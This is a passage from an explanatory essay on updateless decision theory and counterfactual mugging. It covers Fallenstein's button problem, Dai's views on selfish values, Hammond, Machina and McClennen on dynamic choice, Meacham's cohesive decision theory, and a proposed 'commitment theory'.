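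The two Bayesian rules rank policies the same way when the agent's policy has no effect on where it makes the observation. In that case *M* depends only on the world, so the sum in the denominator is the prior probability of the observation. This probability is positive and the same for every policy, so dividing every score by it doesn't change the ranking.

In the counterfactual mugging, that number is 0.5, because the agent sees tails in the tails world whatever its policy is. Paying scores −$100 under the naive rule and −$50 under the pseudo-Bayesian rule. Refusing scores zero under both, so both agents refuse. Only the simple updateless rule gives paying a score of $4,950. Testing whether either reading of updating works in general requires a case where the policy affects in which worlds the agent makes its observation.

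### The button

Fallenstein's example is set in the year 2100. Omega wakes you and explains that it kidnapped you in 2014 and has kept you in suspension ever since. It hands you a box with a red button. Pressing the button costs you 1 unit of utility and does nothing else. (Fallenstein originally attached a terrible harm to the button, but later agreed that losing $1 would have made the point just as well.)

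Omega adds that either humanity has survived and flourished, and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has wiped itself out, and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. In any other case, Omega would still have woken you, but without giving you a button. If humanity is gone, you can't bring it back.

Suppose survival and doom are equally likely under the prior, survival is worth 1,000 and doom 0, and Omega's predictions are wrong 1% of the time. There are then four possible worlds.

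| World | Prior probability | If you would press | If you wouldn't press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, correct prediction | 0.495 | Button, 999 | No button, 1,000 |
| Survival, wrong prediction | 0.005 | No button, 1,000 | Button, 1,000 |
| Doom, correct prediction | 0.495 | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Doom, wrong prediction | 0.005 | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

The naive Bayesian agent has a button in its hand, so it considers only the entries with a button. If it would press, 99% of the remaining probability is on survival, and its expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000 − 1 = 989. If it wouldn't press, only 1% is on survival, and its expected utility is 10. So it presses, apparently to save humanity.

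The simple updateless agent uses all four rows. Pressing is worth 499.5 and not pressing is worth 500, so it doesn't press the button. The difference is the one unit lost by pressing, multiplied by the 50% chance of having a button to press.

For any value of survival *R* and any error rate *e*, the comparisons are:

- **Naive Bayesian:** (1 − *e*)*R* − 1 for pressing, *eR* for not pressing
- **Simple updateless:** *R*/2 − 1/2 for pressing, *R*/2 for not pressing

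The updateless agent never presses. When *R* is 1,000, the naive agent presses if Omega is right more than about 50.05% of the time.

Pressing is hard to defend. Not pressing is at least as good in every row of the table and better in two. Your choice affects only whether Omega hands you the button in a world where humanity survived or in one where it didn't, and has no effect on whether humanity survives.

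One reader nevertheless thought that anyone who takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem ought to press. Another asked in reply which policy you would commit to before the story begins. Committing to leave the $1,000 pays off in Newcomb's problem, but committing to press doesn't change humanity's chances and leaves you worse off.

Fallenstein concluded that trying to update is hopeless in general, which goes too far. A third reader asked whether the case differs in principle from the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In that imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking because smoking would be a sign of having the gene. Pressing the button is likewise a sign that humanity survived, but doesn't cause it to survive. A CDT agent can update on seeing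 the button and still not press it. Whatever probability *p* it then gives to survival, pressing is worth 1,000*p* − 1 and not pressing is worth 1,000*p*.

The button is therefore a problem for agents that update and also let their choice count as evidence about what Omega predicted. Many people would like to do both, so that they can leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, which CDT doesn't allow, without giving weight to worlds they know they aren't in.

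Fallenstein considered fixing this by ruling out a world only if *no* policy would lead the agent to make the observation there. In the button problem, each of the four worlds contains a button under one policy or the other, so the agent rules out none of them and reaches the updateless answer. Fallenstein rejected the fix as ad hoc because it makes an agent's choice depend on which other acts happen to be available.

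For example, suppose that in the mugging, an agent asked for $100 after tails can also burst into song. After heads, Omega shows a fake tails to anyone it predicts would sing, and otherwise behaves as usual. The agent does not intend to sing, but a policy of singing would make it see tails in the heads world, so the repaired rule no longer excludes that world. An agent that would have refused to pay now pays, only because it can sing.

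### Indifference and the value of not existing

The pseudo-Bayesian agent presses the button too. Like the naive agent, it counts only the entries with a button, but it leaves out the rescaling. Pressing scores 0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1 = 494.5, and not pressing scores 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. The policy determines which worlds contain a button, but the total probability of receiving one is 0.5 either way, so the scores are half the naive agent's and the ranking is the same.

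The agent's reasoning is different, and in a way more coherent. It knows it can't affect humanity's chances, but it can affect whether the person holding the button lives in a flourishing world or an empty one, and it cares only about that person. It is indifferent to worlds in which nobody holds the button and its present self is therefore an l-zombie.

Fallenstein thinks that if you really had these preferences, you should press the button, and even simple updateless decision theory would recommend it. But these preferences are very strange. In the worlds without a button, Omega still wakes someone who has your memories and was exactly like you until a few seconds ago. You would have to be indifferent to that person, and to everyone else in their world, just because Omega didn't hand them a box.

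A commenter proposed something similar for the earlier case in which Omega offers to save or destroy humanity. An agent that values only outcomes in its own world can follow the updateless rule and still choose to save humanity. Fallenstein agreed, because a decision theory takes an agent's values as given. But when Fallenstein imagined being an l-zombie whose choices affected the real world, the real world still seemed to matter.

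Perhaps, then, the pseudo-Bayesian rule is only a convenient way of writing down what updating does, not a description of anyone's values. Fallenstein objects that the rule, unlike updating, requires a utility for worlds in which you don't exist as the one making the choice.

Adding the same constant *c* to every utility normally doesn't change any decision. Under the naive rule, every policy's score rises by *c*, so the ranking stays the same. Under the pseudo-Bayesian rule, a policy's score rises by *c* times the probability that the agent makes the observation. If that probability depends on the policy, adding *c* can change the decision.

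Suppose that Omega creates an agent if it predicts that the agent would press a button, and that its predictions are 99% accurate. The agent's life has a utility of 5, and pressing the button reduces this by 1. The pseudo-Bayesian agent scores pressing at 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 and not pressing at 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, so it presses. Now subtract 10 from every utility, so that life has a utility of −5. Pressing then scores 0.99 × (−6) = −5.94 and not pressing scores 0.01 × (−5) = −0.05, so the agent doesn't press. The naive agent doesn't press in either case, because it compares 5 with 4 in the first and −5 with −6 in the second.

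Fallenstein found a utility for not existing among intuitions about what is good, but not among intuitions about how to respond to evidence. This is a fair reason to deny that updating *is* a kind of indifference to the worlds ruled out. It doesn't show that nobody could be indifferent to them, and a person deciding whether a life would be worth having has to assign a utility to not existing anyway.

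### Caring less about other branches

Dai replied to Fallenstein that there are positions between caring fully about other branches and not caring about them at all. An agent might care somewhat less about worlds in which it doesn't exist as the observer making the choice. Or it might have one set of values about other people, which never changes, and another about itself, which changes as it makes observations.

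Dai's example is a mugging with much closer stakes, in which Omega asks for $100 after tails and would have paid $101 after heads. A fully updateless agent pays, since its expected gain is 0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100, or 50 cents. Suppose instead that an agent cares less about the heads world once it has seen tails, giving it a weight of *d* relative to 1 for its own world. This agent pays only if *d* × $101 is more than $100, so it refuses if *d* is even slightly lower than 1, at about 0.99 or below.

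| Weight on the other branch (*d*) | Reward above which it pays $100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100 |
| 0.5 | $200 |
| 0.1 | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 |
| 0 | It never pays |

This matches the way many people feel about the mugging. Refusing to give up $100 for someone else's $101 in a world that never happened seems sensible, while refusing when the reward is a million times larger might seem small-minded. But a discount doesn't make the agent's earlier and later preferences agree. Before the toss, an agent with *d* = 0.5 wants to be a payer whenever the reward is above $100. After tails, it will pay only if the reward is above $200. If the reward is $150, being a payer is worth $25 before the toss, so the agent would spend up to $25 to force itself to pay after tails, even though it won't want to pay then.

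Discounting other worlds also does little to solve the problem with the button. An agent that gives worlds without a button half weight, and otherwise reasons as the pseudo-Bayesian agent does, scores pressing at 494.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 497 and not pressing at 5 + 0.5 × 495 = 252.5, so it presses. With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone only if it cares about the other worlds at least 99.9% as much as its own. When something as important as humanity's survival is at stake, even a slight preference for its own branch can lead an agent to press.

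Dai's other suggestion does better here. If you value humanity's survival for other people's sake, you value it equally whether or not you hold a button. Both policies then score 500 on that part of your values, so the choice depends on what you would lose by pressing. In the mugging, someone who would give the money to charity pays Omega, even for a reward of $101, while someone who would spend it on themselves refuses.

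However, you might yourself benefit from humanity's survival, because you would rather live in a flourishing civilisation than be the last person alive. Suppose this benefit is worth *s* to you and you apply the naive rule to the part of your values that concerns yourself. That part then comes to 0.99*s* − 1 if you press and 0.01*s* if you don't, so you press if *s* is more than about 1.02. Separating the two parts therefore helps only if *s* is small, or if you don't treat pressing as evidence about which world you are in.

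### Freezing, rewinding or keeping selfish values

Dai was considering these compromises because UDT leaves little room for the way people ordinarily care about themselves. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post from 2011, Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

- **Values about perceptions.** The agent cares only about what it perceives. One example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that acts to maximise a reward signal it expects to receive.
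- **Fixed values about the world.** Its builders give the agent a detailed description of itself, and it always cares about whoever fits the description.
- **Changing values about the world.** The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

Agents whose values concern perceptions, or change with each observation, refuse to pay Omega. They are also unstable, because before the toss they would want to rewrite themselves to pay. Fixed values avoid this problem, but humans are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. Dai suggests that people may have perception-based or changing values, or may once have had them and later replaced them with fixed ones.

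One commenter saw no mystery here, arguing that you come to care about your own pleasures and pains because you are connected only to your own nervous system and so feel no others. Dai replied with a case in which someone is about to copy you, and one of the two people will then have to choose between 1 unit of pleasure for themselves and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, if you are selfish, you hope the person who chooses will pick the 2 units, since you expect both people to continue your life. But that person will be selfish too, and will take the 1 unit.

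Copying separates belief from concern more clearly than the mugging can. Both people live in the same world and know that the other exists, so neither has ruled anything out. An updateful agent that cared equally about everyone would choose the 2 units. Someone who takes the 1 unit must therefore care less about the other person than they did before the copying. They knew then that there would be two people and cared about both, which counts against saying that they always cared about "me" and have only now learned who that is.

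However, selfishness might itself be a matter of belief. Another commenter asked whether people really value themselves more than others, or tacitly and wrongly assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. The commenter suspected that no discovery about the brain could settle this without a moral judgement about what to count as someone's true values. Similarly, if a person who refuses to pay Omega says that the heads world isn't real, they may sincerely believe it, or they may mean that they don't care about that world.

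A selfish agent can notice that its values shift with its observations and ask what to do about it. According to Dai, a machine whose values shift this way would make its present values permanent, because it judges every option by those values. Humans also judge themselves by their ideas about what is reasonable, which allows two further responses. They might decide that the shift was a mistake and restore their earlier values. Or they might let their values keep shifting, because they want a way of making decisions that doesn't feel too alien.

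| Response after seeing tails | This mugging | Tomorrow's mugging, if the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze present values | Refuse | Pay |
| Rewind to before the toss | Pay | Pay |
| Keep changing | Refuse | Refuse |

Freezing lets the agent keep its $100 today and still gain from any later mugging. The people who will see heads and tails tomorrow have both observed everything the agent has observed so far, so it still cares about both of them. Rewinding has no obvious stopping point, because if observing tails was a bad reason to stop caring about someone, so were all the agent's earlier observations. Dai noted that an agent that rewinds to before its first observation is no longer selfish at all. He didn't know which response is right, and thought that selfishness might raise as many philosophical problems as altruism.

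Some selfish agents would pay Omega. One commenter pointed out that an agent could care about one particular individual, including the versions of that individual in worlds that never came about. Such an agent pays because the person who receives $10,000 after heads is the individual it cares about. It doesn't need a full description of itself from birth, since it could simply point to itself. The commenter compared this to a number in a computer's memory that gives the location of data on the same machine, and still leads to the right data if someone moves the computer. An agent refuses only if its values refer to *this branch*, which selfishness alone doesn't require.

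### Whether the refuser is consistent

An agent with indexical values, which refer to "me" or "this world", cares only about the tails world after the coin lands tails. Keeping the money is better by $100 in that world, so the agent is not mistaken about what it wants when it refuses to pay. Any inconsistency must be between this preference and its earlier ones.

Let *h* and *t* be the weights that the agent gives to what happens after heads and after tails, combining probability and concern. The ratio of *h* to *t* must stay the same for the agent's preferences before and after the toss to agree whatever the reward is. Before the toss of a fair coin, an agent that cares equally about its two possible futures has a ratio of 1. After tails, the ratio remains 1 under UDT, falls to *d* with a discount, and falls to 0 for an agent that has ruled heads out or stopped caring about it. An agent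 that cares equally about everyone but updates its beliefs also wants, before the toss, to pay if the coin lands tails, and then refuses when it does, so indexical values are not the only source of the conflict.

In economics, updating usually guarantees this kind of agreement. Siniscalchi (2011) explains that if someone updates by Bayes' rule and her attitude to risk doesn't change, the course of action she considers best at any point is also best by her earlier preferences. This guarantee covers standard decision problems but not the mugging, because Omega's prediction links the branches. Someone who refuses to pay therefore can't use it to show that their earlier and later preferences agree.

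An agent could consistently refuse if its ratio had always been 0, but hardly anyone has values like that. The agent would have cared only about tails even before the toss, so it would have agreed to lose its house after heads in exchange for a penny after tails. If the coin had landed heads, it would have had no interest in its own future.

The blue-sky mugging is a more natural case. An agent that has only ever cared about worlds with a blue sky can refuse without going against any preference it has ever had.

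In the ordinary mugging, the refuser does have an earlier self who disagreed. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, discusses the principle that the acts a person chooses at different times should add up to an optimal plan. He expects it to fail if the person's preferences at those times are not aligned, much as two people in a prisoner's dilemma can each choose sensibly and end up with a result both dislike. The agent before the toss and the agent after tails are in a similar position if the later one has stopped caring about heads, so the overall result is unfortunate but neither of them is irrational.

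DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* defends the later self without supposing that its values have changed. It draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of *time-slice rationality*, which treats "you" at different times as separate decision-makers. Your earlier and later selves may want the same things, but they have different evidence, and neither has a privileged view that the other must adopt. Your later self is responsible only for its own choice. Intending to leave the $1,000 if you see a full box doesn't oblige you to leave it once you do, any more than announcing your support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it.

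This makes the refuser as consistent as time-slice rationality requires, but someone who thinks rationality also requires consistency over time will find that standard too weak. The two sides agree about what to do before the toss. DiGiovanni accepts that an earlier self should bind a later one if it can, and even that persuading yourself of updatelessness might be reasonable at that stage. An agent with indexical values that expects to meet Omega tomorrow should therefore keep those values from changing, starting today, if it can. If it meets Omega without having done so, the values it has then give it no reason to pay.

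## Whether branches that did not happen can give reasons

If an agent is sure the coin landed tails and cares only about the tails world, its beliefs and values give it no reason to pay. If it has a reason, that reason most likely comes from the plan that includes paying. Economists and philosophers were debating whether plans can give reasons long before anyone proposed thought experiments about Omega. Their examples involve people who make a series of choices with chance events in between.

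The argument depends on two principles. *Separability* is the principle that a choice should depend only on branches that can still happen. *Dynamic consistency* means continuing to prefer the plan one preferred at the start. In ordinary decision problems, an agent that maximises expected utility and updates on what it learns can satisfy both. In the mugging, it can't satisfy both if it judges before the toss that paying after tails is the better plan. After tails, it must pay the $100 to be dynamically consistent, but separability doesn't let it count the $10,000 from the heads branch as a reason to pay.

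### The coin and the treat

The economist Peter Hammond defended separability in 1988. He represented decision problems as trees in which a person chooses at some forks and chance determines the branch at others. Hammond held that what people do at a fork should depend only on the outcomes they can still reach from it, as if the rest of the tree had never existed. He showed that anyone who behaves this way in every tree must satisfy the main axioms of expected utility theory.

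The most important of these is independence. Suppose Ann prefers a trip to Rome to a trip to Paris. Independence requires her also to prefer "a book if heads, Rome if tails" to "a book if heads, Paris if tails". If she instead prefers the second gamble, she will plan before the toss to choose Paris after tails. But once the coin has landed tails, she can no longer get the book, and she chooses Rome. Her destination therefore depends on whether she had to choose before or after the toss, even though the options were the same, and Hammond thought it shouldn't.

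Mark Machina, another economist, replied in 1989 with a story about a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than just give it to one of them. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this preference, because an even chance of two equally good outcomes is worth as much as either outcome. She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat and those are her options now. By this reasoning she should toss again whoever wins, and nobody would ever get the treat. She tells Benjamin that he has had his chance.

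Machina argues that someone whose preferences weren't separable across branches to begin with has no reason to treat the branches as separable partway through. Benjamin can no longer win, but the chance he had is still part of what makes it acceptable to give Abigail the treat. A defender of paying Omega argued similarly on the forum that without the heads branch, the mugging becomes a different problem, in which a stranger simply asks for $100.

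The mother's choice is easier to defend than paying Omega, though, because both children are in the room and whether she treated Benjamin fairly is a fact about the actual world. A defender of separability can count "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat as a favour" as different outcomes, which makes the mother's preferences separable. Redescribing the outcomes in this way would help defend paying Omega only if the person paying valued keeping to a good policy for its own sake, and Nesov's agent wants only money.

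Paying Omega doesn't violate independence, because paying and refusing lead to different results on both branches, whereas Ann's two gambles give her the same book after heads. Hammond's trees also contain no predictors, so nothing on one branch depends on what the person would do on another. One can therefore accept his argument for ordinary trees and still pay.

Garrabrant draws the more radical conclusion that anyone who still cares about the worlds their observations rule out should also have doubts about maximising expected utility. As far as he knows, every argument for maximising it assumes that people stop caring about those worlds. An updateless agent makes a single choice among policies, each amounting to a lottery over outcomes, and it could take the lottery it likes best. UDT, as defined here, does maximise expected utility, but an agent can ignore its observations without maximising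 expected utility. A commenter replied that some kind of coherence between an agent's separate acts seems desirable in itself, which is a reason to doubt updatelessness as well.

The philosopher Edward McClennen described an alternative to separability, called *resolute* choice, in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because it is the plan, whereas a *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will do later and picks the best plan it can expect to carry out.

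Parfit's hitchhiker shows the difference. You are dying of thirst in the desert with no money. A driver who is very good at predicting people will take you to the city only if she expects you to pay her $1,000 when you get there. A selfish sophisticated chooser knows that it won't pay once it is safe. The driver knows this too, so she leaves it behind and it dies. A resolute chooser plans to pay, so the driver rescues it, and it pays when it reaches the city.

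### Theories that recommend their own replacement

Suppose a sophisticated chooser learns of the mugging a day in advance. It expects to refuse, and it can see that refusing will cost it $4,950 on average. It would pay up to that amount for a way to force itself to hand over the money, such as the contract in *Counterfactual Mugging*. If it is a program that can edit its own code, it can rewrite itself to pay.

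Defenders of UDT argue that something must be wrong with a decision theory that recommends its own replacement. CDT and EDT both do this when an agent expects to meet Omega, and UDT doesn't.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers when such a recommendation is a fault. Following a suggestion by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, he calls a rule *self-recommending* if it ranks following the rule at least as highly as any other way of acting. A rule can fail this test for innocent reasons. For example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget this before they can bet on it, would like their later self to bet on heads whatever it then believes. Someone who cares about other people's happiness, but expects to care only about money later, would like their later self to ignore its new values.

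Meacham therefore applies the self-modification test only to agents who will update in the normal way, keep the same values and almost certainly follow the rule. Evidential decision theory still fails the test when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, because an evidential decision theorist who hasn't yet looked would prefer to be someone who leaves the $1,000. In the mugging, an agent that stops caring about the heads world after seeing tails has not kept the same values, so its wish to bind itself beforehand doesn't show that its decision theory is faulty. The argument from self-modification is therefore stronger against people who say that seeing tails changes only their beliefs.

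Another worry is that any theory can fail the test in a hostile enough world. If someone gives $1 million to everyone who doesn't follow UDT, even UDT would recommend switching. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) exclude such cases in *Understanding Trust* by assuming that the world is fair. It is fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk in another direction, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Omega's offer is fair in this sense, because the reward depends only on what the agent would do when asked for $100.

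Another question is how an agent should judge decision theories. If an evidential decision theorist asks which act will have the highest expected value in each future situation, as judged in that situation, the answer will always be the act EDT recommends. The forum defender called this circular, since any theory can approve of itself this way. He thought the agent should ask which theory has the highest expected value *now*. By that standard, updateful theories do worse than UDT in the mugging. An agent that adopts UDT also won't regret it later, because it will still be using UDT to judge the request when Omega asks for the money.

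But an agent that rewrites itself doesn't always become a follower of UDT. Garrabrant uses "son of X" for the agent that a follower of theory X would turn itself into. He finds such agents hard to reason about and doubts that they are worth much as theories. He remarks that if you had a good reason to like son of X, you would probably call it something else. What son of X would do also depends on when the original agent had its chance to bind itself.

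| When the agent can first bind itself to pay after tails | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega makes its prediction | Binds itself | Binds itself |
| After the toss and the prediction, but before it learns the result | Doesn't | Binds itself |
| After it sees tails | Doesn't | Doesn't |

In the second row, the agent can no longer cause Omega to predict payment by binding itself, so a CDT agent sees only a possible loss of $100. For an EDT agent, binding itself is still good evidence that Omega predicted payment. Meacham makes the same point about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. There, a CDT agent takes both boxes even if it can bind itself. A UDT agent pays in all three rows and never needs to bind itself.

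### The agent who hears of it too late

The third row is the original mugging. According to LessWrong's entry on the case, people generally agree that you should commit in advance to paying if you can, and disagree only about what to do if you didn't commit.

Chris Leong explained on the forum why the argument doesn't simply carry over. In Newcomb's problem, if you act as though you had committed yourself to leaving the $1,000, you will usually find that the predictor treated you as committed, and you get the million. After tails, you do better to act as though you had never committed yourself, because you find that you never had, and you keep your $100. You *would* have made the commitment, but we still need an explanation of why that matters now. McClennen's resolute chooser doesn't provide one, since it carries out a plan that it actually made.

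The defender answered that decision theory is thinking ahead. Anyone reading about the mugging is considering it before it happens to them, and can see that it would be better to be someone who pays. Leong thought this came close to winning by definition, since the agent in the story isn't thinking ahead, even if the reader is. Leong also thought it was circular to argue that payers do better on average, because the average includes the heads branch, and the dispute is about whether that branch should count. The defender thought Leong was begging the question too, by starting from the tails branch alone. Leong partly accepted this, having taken the updateful view as a default because most people start there.

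Uncertainty about who is right might seem to favour paying. If UDT is correct, paying is worth $4,950, and if it isn't, paying costs $100. Someone who gives UDT a probability *x* should therefore pay if

*x* × $4,950 > (1 − *x*) × $100,

which holds if *x* is more than about 2%. This assumes that one can compare gains across rival theories of rationality, which is itself controversial. Even if it is good advice for someone facing Omega, as Leong pointed out, it doesn't help anyone work out which theory is correct.

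### Binding oneself, or acting as if one had

In 2004 the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in other cases where it leads to disaster, such as one they call Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another, each in half the time of the one before, so that the offers end after two minutes. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to her, the next is worth 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is a loss of 10 to her. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so Eve is better off taking each one whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9.

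Eve would be fine if she could bind herself to stop after, for example, a hundred pieces. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that her decision theory isn't at fault. They argue that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that this inability is bad luck rather than irrationality. Someone who refuses Omega can give the same defence, since they would have signed a contract the day before if anyone had offered them one.

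Meacham rejects the defence because giving Eve the power to bind herself adds to her options and so puts her in a different situation. Doing well in that situation doesn't justify a disastrous result in the original one. He gives the example of a man trying to avoid Death, an excellent predictor who will be waiting in whichever city she expects him to visit. If the man had a coin whose fall Death couldn't predict, he could use it to choose a city and would have a 50% chance of survival. But that doesn't help to decide what he should do without such a coin.

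The defence would work if every theory led to disaster without binding, since nobody can be at fault for failing to do the impossible. Meacham therefore constructs a theory that doesn't. Under *cohesive decision theory*, an agent does whatever it would have bound itself to do. For each strategy *s*, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, it calculates

CoEU(*s*) = Σ_w *ic*(*w* : *s*) · *iu*(*w*),

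where *ic*(*w* : *s*) is the initial probability of world *w* on the supposition that the agent follows *s*, and *iu* is its initial utility function. It then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present problem. This is very close to UDT, reached from a different starting point. Unlike resolute choice, it doesn't require willpower or any earlier plan, so it applies to an agent who first hears of the mugging after tails.

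Several people asked Meacham why anyone should act on their initial probabilities instead of their current ones. He replied that the question, if it means "why not do what is reasonable by my current probabilities?", assumes that standard decision theory defines what is reasonable. The strategy takes account of what the agent has learned, because it can assign different acts to different states of belief. He favors cohesive decision theory because he thinks it gives better answers than the standard theories in cases like Eve's.

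That is weaker support in the mugging. Eve's choices leave her worse off in the only world there is, and she would regret them by any standard, but someone who refuses Omega after tails is $100 better off than someone who pays. If we accept a theory because it gives intuitively correct answers, we can't use it to show that the disputed answer is correct.

Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory also has some odd results. In one case, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, even though she will probably drink there.

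He also describes a version that uses the agent's *current* utilities. Both versions leave open what the initial probabilities are, a question that comes up again with mathematical facts. The two versions give different answers for an agent that stops caring about the heads world once it has seen tails. By its initial utilities, paying still scores $4,950. By its current ones, outcomes after heads are worth nothing, so paying scores 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $100 = −$50, and the agent refuses. Acting as one would have bound oneself to act therefore doesn't settle the choice unless one also decides whether initial or current values count.

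### Builders and successors

Some forum members avoid the problem by asking which decision theory they would want to program into an AI. The builders don't know how future coins will land, so they would choose a theory under which the AI pays, even if it first hears of Omega after tails. They can consider the choice before the toss, which the AI never could. But Omega might have tossed the coin before anyone built the AI, in which case the builders could know the result too. And a good reason to build an agent that pays isn't automatically a reason *for that agent* to pay, particularly if its interests differ from its builders'.

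Demski and colleagues generalise the relation between builder and machine. They divide an agent into *agent-moments*, each of which makes one decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. An agent that follows CDT and expects the mugging doesn't trust its later self in this sense. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent following the second form of UDT, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any policy that involves rewriting the agent, another produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting it. In a fair world the two policies are equally good, so the agent loses nothing by leaving itself unchanged.

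They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every act, so no agent-moment has to trust another. A realistic agent can't work out in advance everything it will ever do. Dai's original rule, which chooses one response at a time, is more promising, but in the coordination problem that led Dai to revise it, an agent can have good reason to distrust itself. Suppose you press a red or green button, lose your memory of doing so, and then choose again, knowing that this is the second time. You get $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If you think the probability that you pressed red the first time is above 2/3, the original rule has you press red again, even though committing to green beforehand would have been better.

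Demski and colleagues have to assume that such problems don't arise in order to prove that the original rule leads to trust. They also assume that the agent can judge how good its later choice will be without knowing what it is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Even if these assumptions hold, the theorem concerns an earlier self looking ahead, and an agent that has only ever existed after tails has no earlier self to trust it.

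In a 2026 essay, Demski tries to argue for UDT without relying on an earlier self. He distinguishes advising an agent that is already in a situation from designing a procedure and seeing how it performs on a problem. A designer can object to a problem if the procedure could never end up in it with accurate beliefs. The smoking lesion is open to this objection for CDT, because people who know that they follow CDT, and so expect to smoke, either can't believe the statistics about smokers or can't believe that the statistics apply to them. The objection doesn't apply to the mugging, because agents that pay and agents that refuse both see tails half the time. Those that pay do better on average, but this gives no new reason to pay to someone who thinks the average shouldn't include heads.

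Demski's other argument is that the parts of an agent share a purpose, as a shark's skin helps it glide and its teeth help it eat, so advice to an agent shouldn't set its parts against one another. One way to make this precise is to forbid any policy if another would be better for some of the agent's possible selves and worse for none. In the mugging, this rule forbids neither paying nor refusing, because paying is better for the self that sees heads and refusing is better for the self that sees tails. Demski accepts this, and thinks an agent can treat how the coin lands as part of what it is uncertain about *valuing*. The agent may then refuse because it wants money in the real world.

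### One moment at a time

All these arguments assume that an agent's choices at different times should fit together. Hedden, whose view DiGiovanni used to defend the later self, denies this. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* compares a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day, without any new evidence, to a conference at which physicists hold a dozen different views. Only the fickle physicist seems irrational. According to Hedden, this is because he has the same evidence all day, while the physicists at the conference have different evidence. If so, the comparison doesn't show that people must agree with their earlier selves in a way that they needn't agree with others.

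Hedden's main argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But we can work out what the duplicate in Los Angeles should believe without settling this, because it depends only on her evidence. Hedden concludes that no requirement of rationality directly links what you should think now to what you thought earlier. He therefore rejects even standard updating, which ties your new beliefs to your old ones, and replaces it with a rule about what to believe given your present evidence.

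That paper is about belief, so extending it to action takes a further step. If that step is sound, an agent that has seen tails owes its earlier self nothing, and the argument from commitment fails. But UDT doesn't have to appeal to an earlier self. The prior could be the set of probabilities that would be reasonable with no evidence, which is one of the readings Meacham considers for his own theory. "Carry out the policy that is best by that prior" is a rule about what to do now, and it doesn't refer to anyone's past. Time-slice rationality is therefore an objection to one popular argument for UDT, but not to UDT itself.

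DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* also addresses this version, though it is mainly about bets in which an agent loses money whichever way a coin lands, because it acts on beliefs about its own place in the world. DiGiovanni replies that a loss foreseeable from some earlier standpoint doesn't matter to an agent that never occupied that standpoint. EDT recommends the best act among those available. If you can commit yourself beforehand, you should. The other acts are then no longer available later, so keeping the commitment doesn't violate EDT. If you are "born into" the problem, you have made no commitment and should refuse.

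This explains the apparent inconsistency well. An agent that commits itself on Monday has different options from one that first hears of the mugging after the coin lands tails, so the same theory can imply different choices for them. If someone takes it as a basic principle that acts should be optimal by the prior, DiGiovanni can reply only that the other branch doesn't exist and that deciding by one's updated beliefs is intuitively appealing. He concedes that he can't show such a person to be wrong.

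### A separate theory of commitment

A 2026 proposal accepts most of this and suggests that defenders of UDT and FDT should stop calling their subject decision theory. On this view, decision theory is about which choices are rational, while *commitment theory* is about how to make your future self act irrationally when that is worthwhile. Almost everyone agrees that it is good to commit yourself before a predictor examines you. You could therefore make one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit yourself to. You can see the advantage of this without believing that other worlds exist or that burning to death can be the rational choice.

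In the proposal, a hitchhiker has already made the great commitment. When he reaches the city, he thinks paying the $1,000 is irrational, but he can't bring himself to refuse because he has become the kind of person who pays. In a retelling of the bomb case, the agent weeps, reaches for the safe box and can't take it. Whether people could bind themselves this tightly by making a resolution is a question for psychology, as the proposal acknowledges.

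For readers who might one day meet a reliable predictor, this is a sensible way to get most of what UDT offers. It doesn't help an agent who first hears of the mugging after the coin has landed tails. Making the great commitment then would cost $100 and bring nothing. The proposal uses decision theory to decide whether to make the commitment, and by that standard the agent should not make it.

The proposal also isn't fully neutral between decision theories. Its author treats the commitment as good by definition and as equivalent to FDT in practice, but how broad a commitment you should make depends on the theory you start with. Someone who follows CDT has no reason to make the commitment cover predictions that others have already made. The author grants this but considers it unimportant, since nobody has yet predicted humans in enough detail. The author doesn't prefer this framing either,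 and thinks that a full defence of such choices has to deal with metaphysics.

### A mugging on both sides of the coin

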